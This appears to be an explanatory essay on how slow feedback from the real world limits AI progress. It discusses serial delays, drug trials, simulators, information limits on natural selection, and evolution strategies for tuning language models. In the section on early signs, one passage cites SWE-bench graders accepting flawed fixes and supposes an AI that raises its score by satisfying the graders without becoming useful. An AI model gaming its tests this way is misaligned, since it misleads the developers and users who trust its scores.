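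AI companies have plenty of text about most kinds of work, but Reed says it usually describes the work without recording how someone did it. He compares training on this text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary rather than games. Programming is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to write code as well as it does today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other kinds of work are now in the position programming would have been in without the internet.

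This argument applies mainly before a system first acts in the world. After that, it has some data to learn from, and a more efficient learner gets more out of them. Some first-time founders succeed with what they learned elsewhere, despite never having run a company. Reed considers whether an isolated laboratory could develop an excellent learner and then release it, but doubts that researchers could tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems. That seems too pessimistic, because they could test the algorithms on unfamiliar games, new software or held-back data, though nobody knows how well success on those would carry over to running a business.

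According to Patel, AI companies hope that practice on millions of checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks and produce agents that can pick up new skills while they work. He regards this as an open question. Reed sees little sign of such carry-over and points to an account by Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments. In that account, an engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix a single observed failure in a leading model.

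### Parallel and serial feedback

Suppose a decision takes a year to show its result. A million copies of an AI system can each make a decision and together collect a million results in that year. But if the system needs 100 successive revisions, each based on the results of the one before, the last result will arrive after 100 years, however many copies are running. With *K* revisions that depend on one another and a delay of *d* before each result,

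time needed ≥ K × d

The number of copies does not appear in this formula, so extra copies save time only if they reduce *K*. Sometimes they can. If a plan has 20 yes-or-no choices and only one combination works, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, and a million copies can try nearly all of them in the first year. With 40 choices, a million copies would cover only about a millionth of the combinations. Trying everything at once also requires knowing the options in advance, and in a long project many of them emerge only from earlier results. For example, a company can't decide how to respond to its first customers' complaints before it has any customers.

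Starting a new batch of attempts every week would bring in results every week, but they would all come from year-old plans. Some tasks don't allow many independent attempts. The United States elects one president every four years, no matter how many copies of a system advise the candidates, and a million copies of the same shop would compete for the same customers.

A more efficient learner might need fewer revisions. If it learned enough from each round to need ten revisions instead of 100, the work would take a decade instead of a century. Patel is right that sample efficiency affects the pace, but even a perfect learner would have to wait a year to see the result of its first attempt.

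Evolution faced the same constraint. Selection acted on whole populations at once, but it could not build on a mutation that had not yet occurred. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, or roughly 240,000 generations at 25 years each. A larger population would have tried more mutations per generation without shortening the generations. Sex helped somewhat by combining useful mutations that had arisen in different individuals.

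AI developers can pool the experience of all their copies after every round, and their learners don't have to grow up first. The delay before feedback depends only on the task, and it can be very short even outside a simulator. Patel gives the example of Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits and learns from which ones programmers accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and programmers usually accept or ignore a suggestion within seconds.

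### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Some feedback in science is fast and some is slow. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

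Checking AI's work uses up some of the time AI saves. Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. How long a check takes depends on the field. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu told Gamble (2026) that computational fields can complete the whole cycle from idea to test on a computer. In physical fields, checking a prediction often means doing the experiment.

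The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted unusually frequent users of AI, and it did not assess whether the untested hypotheses were any good. A backlog also doesn't prove that results are slow to arrive. A laboratory with twice as many staff and machines could clear a queue of unrelated hypotheses twice as fast, even if each experiment still took three months. The survey is good evidence that experiments now hold back many scientists, but it does not show how much of the problem could be solved with money.

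Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an AI system that took two days to propose a hypothesis that a laboratory had spent most of a decade on. The scientists could recognise the right answer because they had already done the experiments. They would still have to do experiments to test a new hypothesis.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) nevertheless found, in *Science at the Frontier*, that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would complete research tasks faster. They also note that speeding up some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain slow.

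### How long it takes to test a drug

The drug rentosertib shows how large this effect can be. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within a few years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Company selects the molecule as its candidate drug | February 2021 |
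| 12-week trial in 71 patients | June 2023 to August 2024 |
| First patient takes the drug in the Phase III trial | September 2026 |
| Last patient enrols | November 2028 (planned) |
| First results | December 2029 (planned) |
| Approval | September 2030 (planned) |

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug. The industry average is 2.5 to 4 years, according to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, so AI may have saved 12 to 30 months. But the next stage, from candidate to planned approval, takes nine years and seven months. In that stage, "you're moving with the speed of traffic," says the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, quoted by Proffitt (2026) in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. The whole project would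 therefore take about 11 years instead of 12 to 13.6, a saving of 8% to 18%. Even if AI had designed the drug instantly, the project would have been only another 18 months shorter.

Biology sets only part of the time it takes to test and approve a drug. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, and each will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. On the company's timetable, enrolment takes 26 of the 48 months between the first dose and approval, treating the last patient takes another 12, and analysis, the application and the regulator's review take the remaining ten. More hospitals could speed up enrolment, since patients can take part at the same time, and the regulator could decide sooner, but neither would shorten the year of treatment. If the drug fails, a redesigned version would need its own trials, so each failure could add years.

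### Simulators and learned models

A simulator can produce in seconds a result that would take far longer to get in the real world. Simulation works perfectly for chess because the rules are fully known, and it can work for robots when engineers understand the physics well enough.

In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube using about 13,000 years of simulated experience, nearly as much as the AlphaStar league used. The engineers couldn't model the real hand exactly, so they randomly varied the simulated friction, the size of the cube and many other properties. Learning to cope with these variations prepared the network for the real hand. A separate program worked out which turns would solve the cube, and the network controlled the fingers. The real hand succeeded in 60% of attempts at moderately scrambled cubes but only 20% at the hardest scrambles. Two years later,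 researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia used thousands of simulated robots at once to teach a four-legged robot to walk on uneven ground. Training took 20 minutes, and the learned controller worked on a real robot.

Simulation helps less when researchers need to find out how an experiment will turn out than when they need to find out how a machine will move. In Hall's September 2026 article, James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, says that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Data for building simulators of complex experiments are also scarce. A robot could learn to handle a pipette in simulation, but researchers would still have to test a new drug on real cells to find out whether it harms them.

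Customers and voters are even harder to simulate. Reed borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets reveal preferences nobody could have collected beforehand. A simulated market would have to guess those preferences, and the AI would then learn to satisfy the guesses. Reed concludes that for some tasks, no simulator, however intelligent, could generate the relevant data. Reed may be right about the final test, but a rough model of demand can still rule out many bad plans before anyone spends a year on them.

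An AI system can also learn its own simulator from experience. Patel's example is EfficientZero, which would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours. For every step in the real game, it plays dozens of simulated games in its learned model. Patel imagines a language model doing something similar for a job, by building a simulation of what it has seen and practising in it. He calls this "dreaming" and considers it much more speculative.

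Errors in a learned model add up over time. If it predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get 100 steps in a row right about 37% of the time and 1,000 in a row about 0.004% of the time. Not every error matters, and regular observations can correct many of them. Those observations arrive many times a second in an Atari game, but the important ones in a business may take months, so a system could practise for a long time with a model that contains an uncorrected error.

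### Early signs and existing records

Researchers often use an early measurement to predict a late outcome. In rentosertib's 12-week trial, the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on placebo lost 20. A 12-week result arrives more than four times as fast as a 52-week one. But the groups were small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two averages overlapped. Companies rarely start late trials without encouraging early results, yet several other drugs for this disease have failed in such trials over the past decade.

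The year-long trial also relies on a substitute measure: its main result will be how fast patients lose lung capacity. Patients most want to know whether they will live longer, but waiting for enough deaths to find out could take years more. To learn whether an early measure is reliable, researchers have to observe the late outcome in enough patients, but they can then reuse the measure in later trials.

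Even a reliable early sign can become misleading when a system is trained to improve it. Reed gives an example from SWE-bench, which tests AI systems on fixing problems in real software. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An AI trained only to satisfy the graders could keep raising its score without becoming much more useful to the maintainers.

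Learning from records of past events avoids the wait altogether, because the outcomes are already known. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the clearest breakthroughs in AI for science have tended to come from fields with good existing data, such as structural biology and chemistry. AlphaStar got much of its skill from records of human games, but it needed self-play to reach Grandmaster level.

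Records are less useful for judging actions that people seldom took. For example, if lawyers usually settle their weak cases, trial results provide little evidence of how a weak case would do at trial. Court files also omit most of the discussions and discarded arguments that led to a lawyer's decisions. Reed makes the same complaint about training data in general.

### Whether companies could buy the missing feedback

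*Data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* argues that a lack of data on months-long projects could delay highly capable AI by years or even decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the similar worry that companies would need millions of recorded examples of every job. It concludes that such shortages would slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating. Davidson, whose version of Cotra's model appeared earlier, expects spending to solve the problem. "The market economy will find a way," he told Transformer for its article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

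A company can buy more feedback in parallel. It could pay thousands of businesses to let AI systems work for them, then record the results and train on all of them together. Patel notes that running models for users already takes 30% to 50% of an AI company's computation, yet the companies learn little from that work. If they learned to use it for training, AI systems could quickly get better at tasks that take a day or a week. Any improvement at tasks that take years would come mainly from whatever carried over from the shorter ones.

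Reed told Transformer that the need for data would slow AI research too, because skills such as designing experiments and judging which ideas are promising take real experience to learn. But AI companies already do this research themselves, so they can collect much of that experience without waiting for customers. Many of their experiments run entirely on computers, and the wait for a result depends on how long a model takes to train and test.

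## How much evolution learns per generation

Natural selection provides one round of feedback per generation, when some organisms leave more offspring than others. Estimates of how much information each round can add to a species' genome range from a small fraction of a bit to thousands of bits. If the low estimates are right, animal evolution produced fairly little design information, and a method that learns more from each trial could match it quickly. The high estimates imply much more information, which would be harder to match.

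### What counts as genetic information

*Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) measures what selection has achieved by how unlikely the same result would have been by chance. A result with a one in 1,024 chance counts as ten bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The length of a genome is a poor measure because much of the sequence may be random.

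Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, use a more general version. They compare the probability of each outcome *u* with selection, ψ(u), and without it, φ(u):

D = Σ ψ(u) log₂ [ψ(u) / φ(u)]

If selection makes no difference, D is zero. If it fully determines the DNA letter at one site, D is two bits. If it only makes one letter slightly more likely there, D is a small fraction of a bit, but these fractions can add up across thousands of sites.

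Counting the sites where selection removes changes, at two bits each, can greatly overestimate the information that selection has created. At least 7% of the human genome qualifies, which gives about 49 megabytes. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) show the problem with a model genome of 5 million sites, which starts as a random sequence and evolves until any single change would make it worse. If the sites do not affect one another, about 75% of them must change to reach that point. If every site affects every other, evolution gets stuck after only about ln(3 × 5,000,000 − 1) ≈ 17 beneficial mutations. Selection then removes changes at all 5 million sites, so the count gives 10 million bits, although nearly all of the original random sequence is unchanged.

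### The cost of replacing a gene

In 1957, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated a limit on how fast selection can replace one version of a gene with another. Nelson (2015), in *Haldane's Dilemma*, illustrates this limit with a population of 10,000 in which each individual produces ten offspring. Even if all of a carrier's offspring survived, a new mutation would need at least four generations to reach everyone. As it spreads, individuals without it must die or fail to reproduce to make room.

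Haldane called the total number of these failures, divided by the population size, the cost of selection. In the simplest case, where each organism has one copy of each gene, a version that starts at frequency p₀ has a cost of

−ln p₀

For a starting frequency of one in 1,000, that is 6.9 times the population. Mammals have two copies of each gene, and the old copy can hide the benefit of the new one, so Haldane used 30 times the population. If selection can remove 10% of the population per generation, each replacement takes 30 / 0.1 = 300 generations. Nelson allows at most 500,000 generations since humans and chimpanzees separated, enough for about 1,700 replacements in each line. Many biologists doubted that so few could explain the differences between the species.

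Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, had already converted this cost into information. A gene version carried by one individual in 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of taking over by luck, so its success is worth log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits, for a cost of 6.9. The ratio is the same for any starting frequency:

H = L / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 L

L is the cost per generation and H is the information gained. With his estimate of L = 0.199, the gain is 0.29 bits per generation. Assuming roughly one generation a year, that adds up to about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, over the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

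The biologist Darlington argued that Haldane had overestimated the cost, partly because rapid replacement in small local groups reduces it. He still thought the cost was high enough to keep complex organisms from ever fully adapting to a changing environment.

Robert Worden reached a similar limit in 1995 by looking at traits rather than genes. As Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, explains, a species that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed gains one bit. If each pair has *b* offspring, the long-run gain is at most about

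log₂(b / 2) bits per generation

In a stable population, an average of two offspring per pair survive to reproduce. Selecting two out of four offspring halves the possibilities, which gives one bit of information, and selecting two out of 16 gives three bits. All the species' traits share this total, so Worden expected any one part of the body to gain only a small fraction of a bit per generation.

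### Whether sex raises the limit

In 1999, the physicist David MacKay published a model with a very different result. In the model, each genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and the fitter half survives. Worden reports that the population gains about one bit per generation if variation comes only from mutation, but on the order of √G bits if parents mix their genomes.

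The square root comes from the spread among random genomes. They have G/2 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Removing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G. With G = 10⁸, Worden's figure for humans, the gain is about 4,000 good bits. Mixing the survivors' genomes restores most of the spread, so selection can raise the average by nearly as much in the next generation. Without mixing, the population soon consists of near-copies, and further gains depend on new mutations. Neher, Shraiman and Fisher (2011) point out in *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations* that an asexual population can combine mutations only if they arise in the same lineage.

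Kimura's definition measures how unlikely a genome is to arise by chance, which is different from counting its good bits. About one random genome in five has at least 4,000 more good bits than average, so by this measure the first generation gains only about two bits. However, if selection continued at the same strength, nearly all the bits would be good after 20,000 to 25,000 generations. Chance would produce that genome only once in 2¹⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ attempts, so the average gain is at least 4,000 bits per generation even by Kimura's definition.

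Worden replied in 2022 that MacKay's assumption of additive fitness, in which each good bit helps independently, is too unrealistic for any living species. Whether an enzyme works depends on how the whole protein folds, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one of its enzymes doesn't work, so fitness is closer to a product than a sum. He also objected that nobody could tell the good bits from the bad by examining a genome.

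Worden gives the example of a new sense organ that requires 40 bits of information and evolves in ten steps, each of which raises fitness by 2%. One organism in 16 has the four bits for the first step by chance. With a 2% advantage per generation, these organisms take about 130 generations to become half the population, so all ten steps take about 1,300. Evolution therefore gains about 0.03 bits per generation, and he sees no way for sex to make the steps spread faster.

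This calculation is reasonable for one innovation, but a sexual species can have many spreading at once. A thousand unrelated innovations spreading at that pace would add 30 bits per generation. This holds even if their advantages multiply instead of adding, because when the advantages are many and small, organisms rank in much the same order either way.

A stronger objection, which Nelson attributes to the biologist George Williams, is that no animal could reproduce fast enough. Suppose 10,000 useful gene versions are spreading, each worth 1% in fitness, and a typical individual lacks 1,000 of them. An individual with all 10,000 would have to leave more than 23,000 offspring for each one a typical individual leaves. But if each version is independently missing in 10% of individuals, practically nobody has them all. Most individuals lack between about 940 and 1,060, and an individual missing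 970 leaves about 35% more offspring than one missing 1,000, which is a large difference but one that mammals could manage.

Worden's point about interactions still matters where genes are useful only in particular combinations. Recombination can break up those combinations as well as create them, and Hledík and colleagues acknowledge that it can then be a disadvantage. MacKay's rate is therefore plausible for traits that depend on many genes with small, separate effects, such as body size, but much less plausible for a new organ whose parts must fit together.

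### A general bound

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that does not require additive fitness:

gain per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the size of the population, and *k* is the number of parents that selection chooses for each offspring, which is one for asexual species and up to two for sexual ones. C is the cost of selection, this time measured in bits. It depends on how unequally organisms reproduce:

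C = Σ x(g) w(g) log₂ w(g)

Here x(g) is the share of the population with genome *g*, and w(g) is the expected number of offspring for that genome divided by the population average. If everyone has the same expected number of offspring, C is zero. If half the population is expected to have none and the other half twice the average, C is one bit. When C is 0.1 bits, expected numbers of offspring typically differ from the average by about 37%.

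The bound depends on population size because each generation involves kN choices of a parent. C measures how far selection shifts each choice from a random one, and the bound adds up these shifts. Kimura and Worden in effect allowed the species only C bits per generation, so the new bound is about kN times higher.

#### Why weak selection is most efficient

A population gets close to the bound only when selection on each gene is weak. In an asexual population of 10,000, a single new mutation has a one in 10,000 chance of taking over by luck, so guaranteeing that it takes over gains log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of information. If selection does this in the most drastic way, by letting only the first carrier reproduce, the cost of selection is also 13.3 bits. The population then gains one bit for each bit of cost, although the bound would allow 10,000. All 10,000 offspring have the same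 parent, and most of the selection goes into making the mutation spread quickly rather than into deciding whether it spreads. Very weak selection slightly changes the odds of outcomes that could also have happened by chance, and in a population of N it can gain up to N bits for each bit of cost.

Spreading selection over many genes takes advantage of this. When selection is weak, doubling a gene's advantage roughly quadruples both the information and the cost. But a gene with two versions can hold at most one bit, so the information levels off while the cost keeps rising. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, 40 organisms each had 1,000 genes, and the good version of each gene raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained only 0.088 bits per gene, but 88 bits in total, at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation.

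These results help explain why Yudkowsky's simulation did not match his calculation in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He assumed that mammals gain at most one bit per generation and that removing each harmful mutation takes one death. With one copying error per 10⁸ letters, selection could then protect at most 10⁸ letters of human DNA, or 25 megabytes. In a version of the simulation rewritten by Wei Dai, however, the amount that selection could protect scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation. Hledík and colleagues find that strong selection can maintain about 0.7/μ bits for each bit of cost, where μ is the mutation rate, which is roughly in line with Yudkowsky's estimate. Weak selection with recombination can maintain 1/(4μ²) when the population is large enough, the same inverse-square scaling as in the simulation.

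#### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a sexual species has a population of 10,000, *k* is 2 and C is 0.1 bits. The table compares the general bound with a low limit of 0.1 bits per generation. 300,000 generations of 20 to 25 years each is about the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

| | Low limit | General bound |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per generation | 0.1 bits | 2,000 bits |
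| Gain over 300,000 generations | 30,000 bits (under 4 kilobytes) | 6 × 10⁸ bits (75 megabytes) |
| Individual lives per bit | 100,000 | 5 |

The totals differ by a factor of 20,000. At the low limit, selection could have added about as much information as a page or two of text. The higher bound would allow a tenth of the genome's maximum capacity.

The differences between the species show that the human line did not reach the bound. Nelson puts them at about 30 million letters, or 15 million changes in each line. Listing the position and new letter of every change efficiently takes about 11 bits per change, or 1.6 × 10⁸ bits in total. Selection cannot have contributed more than that, and it probably contributed far less, because most of these changes are thought to have spread by chance.

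Hledík and colleagues give a similar example, in which a population gains 6 × 10⁸ bits in about a million generations at a cost of 0.03 bits, and say it is "unlikely to have happened". Some selection is strong and therefore inefficient, and a changing environment can reverse earlier gains. Removing harmful mutations also takes selection, even when the genome gains nothing. Selection for one gene also affects its neighbours on the chromosome, so nearby genes interfere with one another.

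Even at the bound, each life in this example adds only 0.2 bits to the genome, although the individual's brain spends decades learning. A designed method could easily gain more than that from each full trial. The total information evolution accumulated, and so the amount a designer would have to replace, is much less certain.

Worden applies the low limit to brains. If they gained 0.1 bits per generation for 100 million generations, their design contains at most 10 million bits. The human brain has been growing rapidly for only about two million years, so he argues that at most a few percent of its design is new and that language must mostly reuse abilities that other primates already had. This would encourage AI developers, because it suggests that a small change in design can greatly increase a learner's abilities. But the general bound allows much more new design, so his conclusion depends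 on which limit is closer to the truth for brains.

### How long an eye takes to evolve

Evolution can build a complicated organ in a fairly short time if every small improvement helps. In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, Nilsson and Pelger (1994) started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells and assumed that selection always favoured sharper vision. In their model, the patch deepens into a pit, the opening narrows and a lens forms. According to Stanford University's summary, this takes 1,829 steps, each changing some part of the eye by no more than 1%.

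*The Evolution of Complex Organs* explains that the model allows a change of only 0.005% per generation. The number of generations is therefore

1,829 × ln 1.01 / ln 1.00005 ≈ 364,000

At one generation a year, that is 364,000 years, and about 1,500 such periods have passed since the Cambrian began. Nilsson and Pelger meant it as an upper limit, but it covers only the shape and optics of the eye. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* broadly supports the estimate and notes that a more exact one would have to include the nerve circuits that make vision useful.

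The estimate shows that function can improve greatly even when information accumulates slowly, as long as there is a smooth path. Nobody knows whether the evolution of intelligence had such a path. The estimate doesn't show whether the low or the high limit on information is right, because even 0.1 bits per generation would provide about 36,000 bits over 364,000 generations, or 20 for each of the 1,829 steps, which is probably plenty.

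### Genetic bits and training data

The size of a language model's training data and the information in a genome are different quantities, so their ratio does not measure how efficiently evolution learned. At four bits per token, the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 amount to 6 × 10¹³ bits. This is 600,000 times Kimura's total for animals since the Cambrian, but it does not mean that evolution learned 600,000 times more efficiently.

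Kimura's figure describes lasting change in the genome, after selection has removed nearly all the variants that arose. The figure for Llama 3 describes the input to training, and a network may keep very little of it. For example, a long recording of random noise contains a huge number of bits, but a network would learn nothing useful about the world from it. The corresponding input for evolution would be everything that affected which animals lived and reproduced, including the weather, predators and diseases they met. A reward is also an input, and it carries at most one bit if a rollout can only pass or fail.

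Genetic bits also differ greatly in how large an effect they have. Worden imagines a species of mole in which one gene has switched off the growth of eyes but the instructions for building them remain intact. A tiny change to that gene would restore a whole complex organ. Similarly, a few genes that control how brain cells connect can affect billions of connections.

A measure closer to genetic information would compare the networks that training produces with those that random parameter changes would produce. Even by that measure, a bit in a gene that controls how an animal learns could matter far more than a bit in a parameter that stores one fact.

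## How far gradients and learned models reduce the number of trials

AI developers can get more from each trial than natural selection gets from each organism's life. They can calculate which changes to a network will raise its score, train it inside a model of the task that it has learned, or match it against an opponent of equal strength. In games and other narrow tasks, these methods can vastly reduce the number of trials needed.

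### What a random change reveals

Evolution strategies (ES) work somewhat like mutation and selection. The program makes N copies of a network, adds random noise to every parameter of each copy, and scores them all. It then moves the original network towards the copies that scored well. If εᵢ is the noise in copy *i*, σ is the size of the noise and Rᵢ is the copy's score, the program estimates the gradient as

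ĝ = (1 / Nσ) Σ Rᵢ εᵢ

Small noise changes the score by about σ(g · εᵢ), where g is the true gradient. Copies whose noise points uphill therefore get more weight, and with enough copies the parts of the noise perpendicular to g cancel out.

A large network should need a huge number of copies, because a random direction has almost nothing to do with the gradient. Suppose the network has *d* parameters and *u* is a random direction of length 1. Any *d* perpendicular directions split the gradient into *d* parts, whose squared lengths add up to |g|². A random direction has no preference among them, so on average it captures

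E[(g · u)²] = |g|² / d

In a model with seven billion parameters, a typical random direction is 89.9993 degrees away from the gradient. Thirty random directions together capture about one part in 230 million of the gradient's squared length.

Backpropagation finds all seven billion components of the gradient together. The network first computes its output and score in a forward pass. The algorithm then works back from the score layer by layer, calculating how much each parameter affects the score and reusing each layer's results for the layer before it. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the whole gradient takes about as much as three forward passes. Changing one parameter at a time and measuring the effect would take seven billion forward passes, over two billion times as much computation.

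Backpropagation works only if every step from the parameters to the score is a calculation the program can differentiate. That is true of the prediction error in pretraining, but not of a customer's decision to buy something.

#### Why policy gradients lie in between

A policy gradient method uses backpropagation to calculate exactly how to change the parameters to make an action more likely, but it has to find out by trial and error whether the action was good. If a language model writes 1,000 tokens and receives one reward, the simplest method makes all 1,000 choices more likely or all of them less likely, so it takes many rollouts to learn which choices mattered.

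*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) derives the evolution strategies (ES) update as a policy gradient in which the random choice is a complete set of parameters instead of an action. ES therefore explores billions of dimensions, while ordinary RL explores the much smaller set of possible actions.

In 2019, Vemula and colleagues compared exploring a network's parameters, as evolution strategies (ES) do, with exploring actions. They found that the difficulty of exploring parameters grew with the square of the number of parameters, while the difficulty of exploring actions grew with the fourth power of the task's length and didn't depend on the network's size. ES should therefore do best with small networks and long tasks. By this reasoning, a network with a thousand times as many parameters could need a million times as many trials, so ES looked hopeless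 for large language models.

### Thirty copies of a language model

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, nevertheless used ES to tune language models with up to eight billion parameters, and they needed only 30 copies per update. They write that earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies of networks with at most a few million parameters. (Sarkar and colleagues put the maximum in the best known of those earlier studies at 1,440.)

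The models had to solve Countdown puzzles by writing a formula that combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Each copy answered the same 200 training puzzles and always wrote its most likely next token, so the scores differed only because of the noise in the parameters. Qiu and colleagues rescaled the 30 scores to have an average of zero and used them as weights in the update. After 500 updates, or about three million answers, they tested the models on 2,000 other puzzles.

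They compared ES with PPO and GRPO, two widely used policy gradient methods, and allowed each method the same number of training answers. They searched for good PPO and GRPO settings for each model but used the same ES settings throughout. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
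| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |
| Average of all seven models | 7.7 | 25.6 | 29.1 | 44.1 |

In most cases, ES matched the RL methods' performance with less than a fifth as many answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because RL makes a random choice at every token, which adds a lot of noise to a long answer, while ES makes one random choice per copy of the model.

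Later comparisons were less favourable to ES. In *ESSAM*, Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026) criticised the training on a single fixed batch of 200 questions and used a more standard procedure with school mathematics problems. Plain ES averaged 75.97%, compared with 77.72% for PPO and 78.34% for GRPO. A modified version that favours solutions less sensitive to small parameter changes reached 78.27%. In a later poster, Qiu and colleagues call ES "competitive" with strong RL methods on mathematics, a more modest claim than the Countdown results suggested.

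ES can also outperform GRPO in the same amount of time while using more trials. Sarkar and colleagues found a way to run many slightly different copies of a model efficiently on one graphics processor (GPU). Given the same hardware and time, their method solved 35% of Countdown puzzles and GRPO solved 23%. But ES generated 1,024 answers at once for 618 updates, while GRPO generated 64 at once for 915 updates. If each update used one batch, ES generated about 11 times as many answers in total.

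#### Why so few copies are enough

The most common explanation is that few of the billions of directions matter. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that searching a much smaller space can tune a pretrained model about as well as adjusting all its parameters. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites an extreme case in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters.

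Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that a few "stiff" directions strongly affect the score, while the rest are nearly flat. Many different random changes can then produce the same improvement, because they need to match only in the stiff directions. If the number of stiff directions doesn't grow with the model, the population doesn't have to grow either. They found that small populations still contained copies that beat the original in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but they did not measure how stiff the directions were.

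But ES can make progress even when none of the copies beats the original. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles. Partway through training, all 30 copies were consistently worse than the network they came from, yet that network kept improving. The noise in each copy has almost the same total size, so it does similar damage to all of them, and the differences between their scores still show which directions are better. Moving towards the best copy alone also worked, but less well than combining all 30.

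Dailey and colleagues' mathematical model explains how this fits with the 1/*d* result. Leaving out measurement noise and some smaller terms, the expected gain from one update is

α|g| − α²T / 2N

Here α is the step size and T is the total curvature, the sum over all directions of how sharply the score falls away. The first term is the gain from moving along the gradient, and the second is the loss from irrelevant movement. The best step size gives a gain of N|g|² / 2T. If the curvature along the gradient is q, the best step along the exact gradient gains |g|² / 2q, so ES achieves a fraction Nq / T of that gain.

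If all *d* directions are equally curved, T is *dq* and the share is N/*d*, or only one in 230 million. If only 1,000 directions are curved and the rest are flat, the share is N/1,000, or 3% for 30 copies. Nobody has shown that 1,000 is the right number, but the example shows why the total number of parameters can hardly matter.

At each step, the seven-billion-parameter model still moved about √(7 × 10⁹ / 30), or 15,000, times as far in irrelevant directions as it did along the gradient. Dailey and colleagues report that *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found that the total movement matches that of a random walk to within a few percent. With the settings Qiu and colleagues used, 500 updates would shift a typical parameter by about 0.002, twice the size of the noise they added to each trial copy.

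This drift may harm the model. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that ES can make models lose abilities they already had. Liang and colleagues found that scores often rise and then fall as random movement accumulates in the flat directions, though they saw a similar pattern with GRPO. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls the direct method "ineffective and unstable" for large language models. It proposes searching only a small space built from directions known to reduce the loss.

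The number 30 also depends on the reward. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that earlier researchers had succeeded with a single pair of copies when the score was the model's prediction error, which reflects even a tiny improvement. A pass-or-fail reward often gives both copies the same score, and comparing them then provides no information about how to improve the model.

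#### Why this does not rescue blind search

Developers had pretrained all of these language models by backpropagation before anyone tuned them with ES. *Neural Thickets* attributes the ease of random search partly to the broad region of good solutions that pretraining finds. Even the weakest model in Qiu and colleagues' experiment could read the question and write numbers and symbols. A network with random parameters would produce gibberish, so all 30 copies would fail every puzzle and ES would have no differences in score to learn from.

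Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model from scratch with evolution strategies. The model had six layers, which is tiny by current standards, and predicted text one character at a time. A population of two did far worse than larger ones. The largest population, with 1,048,576 copies, reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte, better than the 3.58 bits of a comparison network trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. But training the evolved model took around 180 times as many GPU-hours. The two networks had different designs, and the comparison network was trained with a basic form of gradient descent that usually works poorly for language models. Both errors are high, since good language models have errors below one bit per byte.

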